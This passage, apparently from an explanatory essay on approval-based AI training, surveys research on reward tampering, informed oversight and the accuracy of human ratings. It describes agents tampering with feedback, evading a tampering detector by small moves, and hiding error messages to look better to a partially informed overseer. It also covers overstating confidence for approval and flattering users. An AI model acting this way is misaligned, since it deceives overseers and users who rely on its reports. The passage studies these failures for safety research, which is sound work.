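Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithms in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent reads each rating from the distance between two blocks. The agent can also move the blocks. Moving one distorts the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading in the episode.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but it lies behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

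| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval PG (asks about the action taken) | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent given the true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The figures are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Approval PG mostly collected apples, but it picked up or threw the blocks when its route passed them. DA-PG tampered no more often than the agent that received the true rewards directly, which had nothing to gain from tampering.

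Switching to approval and myopic optimisation produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Adding decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. That difference is probably real, since tampering rates for these agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, though there were only two runs. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart, since returns varied by up to 1 point. For Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12% and raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9.

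Uesato and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy. They trained a network to detect tampering and penalised a standard agent whenever the detector fired. The agent learned to shift the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people, so they were close to accurate by design. The results are good evidence that DA-PG can cope with interference with feedback on its way from overseer to agent, but they can't show how it would perform with human ratings, whose errors might favour whatever looks impressive.

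The network also had advantages that a person would lack. Its view of the scene didn't pass through movable blocks, so the agent couldn't tamper with it. It could also answer far more queries. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating per second, without sleep, would need more than three years to rate them all. People might need to give far fewer ratings than that, since many of the runs levelled off much sooner and *Deep TAMER* trained its Bowling agents with 15 minutes of human feedback. Uesato and colleagues studied the end result of training and didn't try to reduce the number of ratings.

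One of their additional experiments hints at how the content of approval affects agents. In Seek-Avoid, a second apple-collecting task, a network that hadn't learned to leave the blocks alone often disturbed them, and so did agents trained on its approval. When Uesato and colleagues instead trained the network to avoid tampering, the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Moving a block doesn't reduce true reward, so the first network made no error about the apples, but the agents still took on its habits, as the algebra suggests they would.

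### Actions that inflate their own ratings

Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when the agent can take what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose the agent can edit the dashboard to add 20 points to the next rating, but only if the query is about editing the dashboard. The edit is worth nothing to the shop, and the alternative is still to look for the cause, which is rated at 9.

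An ordinary approval agent gets the full 20 points every time it tries the edit, but a decoupled agent gets them only if it makes the edit and independently asks about it. If it makes the edit on 1% of steps, queries about editing gain only 0.2 points on average, and looking for the cause still scores much higher. Once it makes the edit on more than 45% of steps, the average bonus exceeds 9 and training starts to favour the edit, so the outcome depends on how the agent behaves at the start.

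Uesato and colleagues suggest a proof might exist for this situation if the agent is unlikely enough to choose self-aggrandizing actions. They think this may help explain their results in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold. But Kumar and colleagues note that the blocks mostly allow fixed offsets and can't permanently raise the ratings of one particular action, so the experiment did little to test the harder case.

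The calculation also assumes that the edit lasts for one step. If the edit were permanent, a single experimental edit would add 20 points to every later query about editing. Shah raised a related worry about REALab, where each new episode undoes the tampering. In the real world there may be no reset, and once an agent has overwritten its reward function, it doesn't help that training didn't encourage it to do so.

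### Judging what didn't happen

Decoupling may also make accurate approval harder to give. An overseer who rates the action taken can at least watch it begin. Knox and Stone's trainers saw each Tetris piece land before they scored the move. Under decoupled approval, the shop owner might watch the agent restart the website but have to judge how well a search for the cause would have gone. As Uesato and colleagues put it, she has to model state transitions she doesn't observe.

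What she sees must also affect all her ratings equally. If the restart works and raises her opinion of restarts in particular, the effect is no longer an equal offset on every query, and the proof doesn't cover it. Their network avoided both problems because it scored all the actions from the same view of the scene.

The same change could therefore reduce corruption and increase approval error. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how easily the agent can tamper with the feedback. Uesato and colleagues expect that myopic optimisation alone may be enough if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the path of the best policy. In that case, it would be better to let the overseer rate the action she can see. They think decoupling matters more when each action is large, because an instruction that seems sensible might then start a long series of smaller steps that ends in tampering.

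### Weaker assumptions and changing minds

Nobody seems to have published the proof for self-aggrandizing actions that Uesato and colleagues hoped for. MONA is the closest later method, and Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to it but with stronger assumptions. MONA needs weaker assumptions partly because it does not address the corruption of current ratings, which decoupling was meant to prevent.

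Another line of research allows corruption of any form but limits its total size. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the corruption in each round by the largest change to any action's average reward. The changes may differ between actions, so this would cover self-aggrandizing actions and even the overseer's own errors. But guarantees of this kind weaken as the total grows, so they suit occasional interference much better than a persistent misjudgement. If an owner overrates restarts by 5 points in every round, the total grows by 5 each round, and the guarantee eventually becomes useless.

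Kumar and colleagues also count it as corruption when the agent changes what the overseer thinks. In their example of a personal assistant, the true reward reflects the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, and her later reports are corrupted wherever they depart from those preferences. They also observe that a supervisor with inaccurate news sources may approve of things she would reject if she knew better, whereas inaccurate news would not affect a reward tied to her bank balance.

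Flattery that put the shop owner in a good mood might raise all her ratings equally, and decoupling would cancel the effect. An argument that professionals always restart first would raise only her ratings of restarts, so decoupling wouldn't cancel it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which calls the decoupled algorithms "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", explains why an agent would still have little reason to make that argument. When she rates individual actions, a later change in her preferences doesn't affect the rating of the action that caused it. But if the agent happens to persuade her, it will learn from her new opinion and restart more websites.

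Every proof in this section treats the owner's accurate ratings as a fixed function of the state and the query. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the corresponding assumption about rewards and lets an event's value depend on what the person currently wants. It compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for in that situation, and each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. If the agent can change the owner's mind about restarts, measuring the error in her approval first requires deciding which of her opinions it should match.

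## What would an overseer have to know to approve accurately?

The proofs about decoupled approval assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate. To rate an action accurately, she has to predict how the world will respond to it and what the agent will do afterwards. She also needs any relevant facts that the agent knows and she doesn't, and some way to judge events she can't observe.

### How the world will respond

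Suppose the software agent proposes moving the online shop to a cheaper hosting company. The move saves 3 points, but there is a chance p that the new servers can't cope with the Christmas rush, which would lose the shop 20. The move is therefore worth 3 − 20p, and the owner should approve only if p is below 15%. An owner who estimates p at 10% will approve and one who estimates it at 20% will refuse, and it could take many Christmases to find out which of them is right.

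An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could learn from what happens at Christmas, at least in a simulation that is easy to repeat. This becomes impractical as the delay grows. Christiano points out that no agent can learn by trial and error about effects that take 40 years to appear, so someone has to forecast them whichever method the designers use.

### What the agent will do next

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives the example of an agent that builds a rocket in simulation. Months before it assembles anything, it makes some bolts of a particular type. The overseer can't tell whether these are the right bolts unless she can predict the design the agent will eventually build. Expertise in rockets isn't enough, because bolts that suit her favourite design may be useless in the agent's.

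This forecast is much more detailed than the one the shop owner needed when she asked whether the agent would repair a fault competently. The more an action's value depends on the details of a later plan, the more of that plan she has to work out in advance.

### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

Someone who commissions an original painting from an agent can't always tell by looking whether it is original. If the agent copied an obscure artist whose work she has never seen, she will overrate the result. Christiano uses this example to explain the *informed oversight* problem, which is how an overseer can find out everything the agent knows about the quality of its proposed action. She could check which pictures the agent looked at while it worked. But if it memorised the artist's painting during training, she would need new techniques to access that memory.

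Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem as difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. It says her rating should be an "efficient estimate" of the action's true value relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent should know nothing that lets it predict where her rating is wrong.

On this standard, a small predictable error can do more harm than a large unpredictable one. Suppose a careful repair of the website is worth 6 points and a hasty one 5.5, but only the hasty one leaves time to write a tidy report. An expert overrates any repair with a tidy report by 1 point, so she gives the hasty repair 6.5 and the agent learns to choose it. Each of a novice's ratings is 3 points too high or too low, with equal chance, and the agent can't predict which. Her ratings still average 6 for the careful repair and 5.5 for the hasty one, so the agent learns to choose the careful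 repair, even though each of her ratings is less accurate than the expert's.

One proposed remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thought process along with its action. The LessWrong page *informed oversight* notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

### Actions that work for reasons nobody can give

Christiano also considers an action that experience shows to be good, although nobody can easily discover why. Suppose the agent finds that clearing a certain folder every night halves how often the website freezes. If the owner approves only of actions she understands, she loses this benefit. Christiano thinks regularities like this may be important to intelligent behaviour, so an agent that had to ignore them would fall behind its competitors.

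Christiano argues that if the overseer approves of clearing the folder because the record shows that it works, she is again vulnerable to whatever the agent knows and she doesn't. For example, the folder might contain the log that records the freezes, in which case clearing it would improve the record without helping the customers.

People take the same risk when they rely on their own experience, but they don't usually search as hard. Suppose 1 trick in 500 erases the evidence of freezes and so produces a perfect record, while the best trick that really works only halves the number of freezes. An owner who tries five tricks has about a 1% chance of trying one that erases the evidence. An agent that tries 2,000 and keeps the one with the best record has a 98% chance of keeping one that does. A good record is therefore much weaker evidence that a trick works when the trick was chosen from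 a large number for its record.

### Is a slightly more capable overseer enough?

Christiano argued that an overseer who judges outcomes might have to be intelligent enough to evaluate the entire future, while one who judges actions needs only to stay smarter than the agent she supervises. One reader took this to mean that the overseer need be only slightly smarter than the agent.

This is plausible for a chess coach. She sees the same board as her pupil, so if she plays a little better she can usually recognise his bad moves. It fails for the painting, because a better painter who has never seen the original still won't notice that it has been copied. Christiano accepts that being more capable must include knowing everything the agent knows, which is a much stronger requirement than being slightly smarter. He also concedes that a long enough search will find actions the overseer misjudges,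 even if an unintelligent process proposes them.

The argument therefore shows that the overseer needs less skill, but only once informed oversight is solved. Whether AI assistants could supply the missing knowledge is a separate question.

### What the overseer can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback with an overseer who sees only part of what happened. She compares whole stretches of behaviour using only something like a log file of each. For each log, she assigns a probability to every course of events that might have produced it, and she tends to prefer the log with the higher expected return under those beliefs. The learning algorithm treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

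In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. They write p_hide for the probability that the overseer assigns to a hidden failure.

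Some illustrative numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success earns 10, a failure −4 and skipping 0, and discarding the error messages costs an extra point either way. The true values are:

normal installation = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

hiding errors = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2

Suppose the overseer gives the log of a successful installation 10 whether or not the agent hides errors, because the log looks the same either way. She gives a visible error −4 and an empty log −5 × p_hide, where p_hide is the probability she assigns to the agent having hidden an error. If half of installations succeed and p_hide is 0.5, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 3.75, compared with 3 for installing normally, so the agent learns to hide them. Normal installation looks better only if p_hide is above 0.8. In simulations by Lang and colleagues,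 the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the value of p_hide that their calculation predicted.

They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The overseer overestimates the agent's policy by more than she would overestimate the truly best one, so the agent's policy looks better to her. In the other failure, *overjustification*, the agent gives up some true return to stop her from underestimating its policy. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the overseer tends to take silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that she would rather not read.

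Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, the truly best policy isn't the best-looking, and each state always produces the same observation. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the overestimate must grow or the underestimate must shrink.

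The same sum applies to approval of a single decision, with action values in place of returns. The CUDA trick might be easier to catch, because an overseer who rates each command before the agent runs it can see that this one discards error messages. Seeing the command doesn't help her in the same way when the hidden fact is about the state of the machine.

If designers knew the overseer's beliefs exactly, they could try to correct for them. In four simulated settings where the standard method failed, Lang and colleagues found that this correction led to the best action in three, one of them by luck. The correction can't always work, because the feedback lacks some of the necessary information. The overseer can't distinguish a normal success from one with error messages switched off, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two.

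In theory, an overseer could make up for what she can't see by knowing the agent well enough. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works would make no error on average, even if she observed nothing. They call this case unrealistic.

### If the agent could warn her

An agent that has information its overseer lacks might warn her. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works out when a warning would help. In the paper's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the human operator can't see from the floor. Only the operator knows how much she would mind an accident.

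A safe grasp is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. That estimate is correct given what she knows. But the bracket is broken, so the grasp is hazardous and her estimate is 889 points too high.

The robot loses 100 points if it asks for oversight. If the overseer ignores what the request implies and keeps her 30% estimate, she will approve the grasp anyway. Asking would then gain nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the accident happens. If they both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, she stops the grasp and they lose 100 points instead of 840.

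Tong proves that an operator who treats requests as uninformative will intervene only if she already puts the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. When the request is a credible signal, that threshold no longer matters, and asking is worthwhile if the robot assigns at least a 12% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp. She could also learn about the hazard from experience, but only by letting the robot topple some shelves.

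The proof covers a small model with two kinds of proposal and two kinds of operator, and it is about supervising a working robot rather than training one. It also assumes that the robot and the operator share a reward, so the robot never gains by misleading her.

### When approval depends on confidence

Suppose the shop owner asks the agent how confident it is in each proposed repair, and approves only if the answer is at least 90%. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that benefits both from reporting its confidence accurately and from getting approval. With a threshold like the owner's, its payoff is

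−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × R if approved

−w_C × (r − p)² if not

Here p is the true probability of success, r is the confidence the agent reports and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A set the importance of accurate reporting and of approval.

Take a repair with a 70% chance of success and a reward of 1. An honest report costs nothing but doesn't get approval. Reporting 90% costs w_C × 0.2² = 0.04 w_C and gains w_A, so overstating pays whenever w_A is more than 4% of w_C. In general, the agent overstates its confidence if

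w_A × R > w_C × (threshold − p)²

A heavier penalty for inaccuracy helps with repairs far below the threshold but does little for those just below it. At p = 0.89, overstating is advantageous if w_A is more than 0.01% of w_C.

Lovén and colleagues also prove the "trilemma" of their title. If the most useful action sometimes has too low a chance of success to clear the threshold, no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its confidence truthfully and always get approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report of 70% falls below a 90% threshold. The condition for overstating is more informative because it shows how little the agent has to gain from approval before overstating becomes its better option.

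The owner could compare the agent's reports with how often its repairs succeed, but small overstatements take a long time to detect. The number of outcomes she needs grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the overstatement, so detecting an overstatement half as large takes four times as many outcomes. The model assumes the agent knows its true chance of success exactly. Myopic optimisation wouldn't remove the incentive to overstate, because the agent gets the approval on the same step as it makes the report.

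### Is reward any easier to get right?

Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training requires foresight from the overseer without a clear safety benefit. If an agent sends an email, an overseer who gives rewards can wait to see whether a good reply arrives, but one who gives approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. AlphaGo's designers only needed a program that could recognise a won game. Ngo thinks that if they had needed to understand the merits of each move, the project would have taken years or decades longer.

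Ngo also doubts that approval prevents manipulation. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, she reads the propaganda in her own forecast, and it may persuade her to rate the opening more highly. If her forecasts are too vague for that, Ngo thinks they will also be too vague for her to judge which bolts a rocket needs. He doubts that forecasts can be detailed enough to train a capable agent without also being detailed enough to manipulate its overseer.

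Rohin Shah agreed that approval is harder to give, and that training an agent myopically needn't stop it from thinking ahead. But he argued that small errors in a reward can make disastrous behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He cited an experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

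The worst-case bounds don't support this defence if "small" means numerically small. If every reward is within ε of the truth, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most ε / (1 − γ). An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate therefore loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), the same limit as for approval with errors of up to ε. Rewards also have a smaller range, so the same error is a larger fraction of it. In the earlier example with γ at 0.99, an error of 0.05 was 1/2000 of the range for approval, but it is 1/20 of the range for rewards.

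Shah's point is better understood as a claim about the mistakes people actually make. The boat's designers made an easy mistake when they chose the reward, but the error added up to a large number because the boat collected undeserved points on every lap. An overseer would have had to repeat a similar mistake at every turn. Ngo replied that anyone watching closely enough to withhold approval could also have given a negative reward.

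Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, added that many separate approvals would have to fit together before they produced a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't really separate if the overseer judges every action by whether it serves the same goal. That seems right when one false belief affects many ratings. For example, an owner who wrongly thinks restarting never loses orders will overrate every restart.

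Shah and Ngo came to agree that their main dispute was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and work out consequences only when they face something new. Ngo thinks this is enough when everyone already knows what the agent should do, but not when the agent has to find new strategies. An overseer with a rule against discarding error messages would have caught the CUDA trick without predicting its consequences, but none of the experts' rules of thumb would have led them to approve of AlphaGo's 37th move.

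## How accurate is the approval people give, and how can one tell?

Shah and Ngo disagreed about how well people can judge actions, which can partly be measured. The easiest way is to have two people rate the same actions and count how often they agree. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but for the same reason, agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### Agreement and accuracy

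Suppose the shop owner and her business partner separately answer a yes/no question about each of the agent's proposals: is it better than restarting the site? Each of them is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

Suppose two people decide whether to approve each proposal, and each is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74.5% of the proposals, which is less than the accuracy of either. If they make exactly the same mistakes, because both undervalue a diagnosis that leaves the site frozen, they agree every time but are still right only 85% of the time. If they never make a mistake on the same proposal, they agree on 70%. An accuracy of 85% is therefore compatible with any level of agreement from 70% to 100%.

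Disagreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate people can be. When two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 25.5% of proposals, their error rates must average at least half of that, so their average accuracy can't be above about 87%. They might also be wrong about everything they agree on, so their accuracy could be far lower, and even high agreement wouldn't prove that they are accurate.

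With open-ended questions, people can differ without anyone being wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that two human reviewers of a paper overlapped on only 3.4% of their points. AI reviewers overlapped with each other on 20.9%, perhaps because they notice the same things, so the higher overlap doesn't show that they are more accurate. A criticism can also be correct when other reviewers don't raise it. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

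### Experts, planted errors and later outcomes

A better check is to compare the overseer's ratings with those of someone who knows more or has more time. For example, a server engineer could spend an hour each on 50 proposals that the owner had rated in thirty seconds apiece. But the engineer also makes mistakes. If the engineer is right 90% of the time, the owner is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of proposals. Treating the engineer's ratings as the truth would then underestimate the owner's accuracy. If both learned the same mistaken rule, the comparison will overestimate it instead.

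Another check is to plant errors. Coding agents often ask for the user's permission before they run a command. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests are harmful. A user who grants every request makes the right decision 98% of the time but stops none of the harmful requests, so her approval rate and overall accuracy are poor measures of her vigilance. A tester could slip in some requests with known faults, block them from running, and count how many she grants.

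If the user grants 6 out of 20 requests with planted faults, the best estimate is that she misses 30% of such faults, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The tester also has to count how many sound requests she refuses, since a user who refused everything would catch every planted fault. A tester can only plant faults he has thought of, so an overseer might catch all of them and still miss the copied painting or the useful-looking command that deletes a log.

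The remaining check is to wait and compare the overseer's forecast with what happens. This comes closest to measuring accuracy itself. But as with the move to a cheaper hosting company, a single outcome proves little, and she would need the outcomes of many similar decisions to tell a bad forecast from bad luck.

The records also lack outcomes for the proposals she rejected. If she always prefers a restart to a search for the cause, they will contain many restarts that worked for a day and no searches to compare them with. She could get some of these missing outcomes by letting the agent carry out a few rejected proposals, chosen at random from those that can't do much damage.

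### Praise that depends on the past

All these checks assume that the learning algorithm interprets a rating as the person meant it. Experiments in which people teach simple agents give reason to doubt this.

A trainer might give a virtual dog 10 points for each step towards a goal and take away 5 for each step back. She has ranked the two steps correctly, so a myopic agent would walk to the goal. But because her praise outweighs her criticism, an agent that maximises its total feedback over time can do better by stepping forward and back for ever, gaining 5 points on each round trip. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research, including W. Bradley Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, in which treating human feedback as a reward often led to such "positive reward cycles".

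One response was to treat feedback as a comment on behaviour. "Good" then means that the agent should take that action in that situation, and the agent has no reason to collect as many "goods" as it can. Knox and Stone's TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer's scores, works this way. But it assumes that a trainer's comment on an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption.

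The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step the trainer moved a slider, whose labels ranged from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock, and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

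The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so it wasn't learning anything. Each trainer had been told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved that way. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
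|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: a safe but longer route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three cases, but trainers tended to praise it in a dog that had been behaving badly and scold it in one that hadn't. Knox and Stone had expected trainers' standards to rise as an agent improved. Feedback had also declined during training in earlier studies, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Fatigue can't easily explain why some trainers here praised the step and others scolded it, since they had all trained a dog for the same number of rounds.

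### Are these ratings wrong?

MacGlashan and colleagues think such feedback is useful, and they model it with the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the agent's usual behaviour in state s, so the advantage is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent normally does. In the frozen website example, looking for the cause is worth 9, restarting is worth 5 and ignoring the problem is worth 0. If the agent usually ignores the problem, restarting has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5. Once the agent usually looks for the cause, the advantage falls to 5 − 9 = −4. An owner who praised a restart in January and scolded the agent for one in June could therefore have been accurate both times.

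At any one moment, the ratings still rank the actions correctly, because V(s) is the same for every action in the state and cancels when they are compared. The ranking can be wrong when a learner combines ratings from different times. Suppose it tries restarts mostly in January, when it usually does nothing, and searches mostly in June, when searching has become a habit. It records about +5 for restarting and about 9 − 9 = 0 for searching. Each rating was correct as a comment on the agent's progress, but together they wrongly rank restarting above searching.

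MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person.

The algorithm updates the policy by the same rule as decoupled approval, except that the person giving feedback rates the action the agent actually took. Positive feedback therefore always makes that action more likely. The algorithm uses each rating when it is given and doesn't build up a permanent score for each action.

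COACH also assumes that approval is accurate. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. To meet this condition exactly, the trainer would have to know the agent's current policy, which in practice she can only estimate by watching the agent.

The dog experiment doesn't show that people's feedback comes close to the advantage function. When an "alright" dog takes its usual step, the advantage is zero, yet trainers gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have been scolding it for failing to improve. If they had been following the advantage function, they would also have been harsher on a good dog that got worse, but their average rating for that dog was slightly less negative, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results are strong evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour,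 but much weaker evidence that it follows the advantage function.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback with a games controller. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from parts.

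In one demonstration, the trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to move forward when only the cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as evidence that its score for staying was too high, and had lowered that score below its score for moving. With COACH, the same reward would have strengthened the tendency to stay still.

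The trainer in these trials was one of the paper's authors, so they are weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, with an agent that learned from pixels. The paper treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage, which simplifies the mathematics but assumes more than the dog experiment showed.

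In 2019 Mark Ho, one of the researchers on the dog experiment, and three colleagues published *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, whose title states its conclusion. On this view, a trainer who praises a step may mean "you're getting the idea" and expect the learner to understand her, but simple algorithms don't interpret praise this way. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes an experiment in which people failed to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a trail across a grid of only nine squares.

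This complicates measuring accuracy. If a tester compared the dog trainers' ratings with the true action values, many ratings would look wrong, even though the trainers might know which route was best. Before blaming an overseer's judgement, the tester would have to check that she understood what her ratings were for.

### How often experts agree about AI work

Professional work can take a long time to judge. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare work by AI models with work by human professionals. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and took a professional seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and the finished work without being told who had produced it. Each comparison took them over an hour on average.

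Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a preference count as 0.5. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%.

If every comparison has a right answer, the experts' 70.8% agreement means their average accuracy was at most 85.4%. Their scores differed by 0.292 on average, so they must have been off by at least half of that, or 0.146, on average. If there were no ties and their mistakes were independent, 70.8% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 82%. Taking the majority verdict of three such experts would then raise accuracy to about 92%, but it would not help if all three made the same mistakes.

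Some comparisons may not have had a right answer. The experts considered style and layout as well as correctness, and two competent lawyers may want different things from a memo. Some of the disagreement was probably over work of nearly equal quality, where choosing the worse one matters little. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because their work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This suggests that judging an agent gets harder as it approaches the expert's level.

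The experts worked under good conditions for rating. They had relevant experience (an average of 14 years among those who took part in the project), plenty of time, and finished work to judge. An overseer who gives approval at each step often has none of these. The experts also didn't have to predict what would happen after someone used the work. A contract that reads well might fail in court three years later because of a flaw that every expert who compared it with another contract missed.

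An automated grader built from one of OpenAI's models agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. This does not show whether such tools could make human ratings more accurate.

### When people like the wrong answer

Experts who make unrelated mistakes can correct one another. It is worse if something draws people towards the same mistake, as flattery seems to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people rate AI advice that takes their side in a dispute.

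In one experiment, 804 people each read about one of four disputes and imagined themselves as the person who had described it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is at fault. Each time, the users had blamed the person describing the dispute, but the AI model GPT-4o hadn't. Half the replies in the experiment agreed with GPT-4o and half with the forum. If the forum was right, the replies that agreed with GPT-4o were wrong, and the experiment amounts to a test with planted errors.

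Participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Those who had read a flattering reply rated their own behaviour as 62% more right than those who had read a critical one did, and they were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They again rated the flattering version higher in quality, by 9%. It raised how right they felt by 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 10%, both smaller effects than in the first experiment. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

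People preferred flattery in both experiments, but the evidence that they were mistaken is stronger in the first. In the second, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people may have rated it lower for being unfair. Even in the first experiment, the standard of truth was the verdict of a forum, whose members could share a mistake.

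The peer-reviewed version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added an experiment in which 801 people were told either that a person had written the reply or that an AI system had. What they were told did not significantly affect how much flattery changed their view of the dispute. Warning people that they are reading AI output may therefore do little to improve their judgement.

Measuring agreement between raters does not detect this kind of error. A thousand users could agree closely while each rated flattery slightly too highly, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to flatter.

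### Ratings before and after regret

Users also rate AI systems outside experiments, and some of their conversations show what happened afterwards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might leave users less able to run their own lives. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors were at the University of Toronto, one of them also at the ACS Research Group.

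The researchers used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might agree that the user's neighbours were conspiring against him, or write every message he sent to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

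Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average, but users who had acted against their own values gave far fewer. Some of the latter had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

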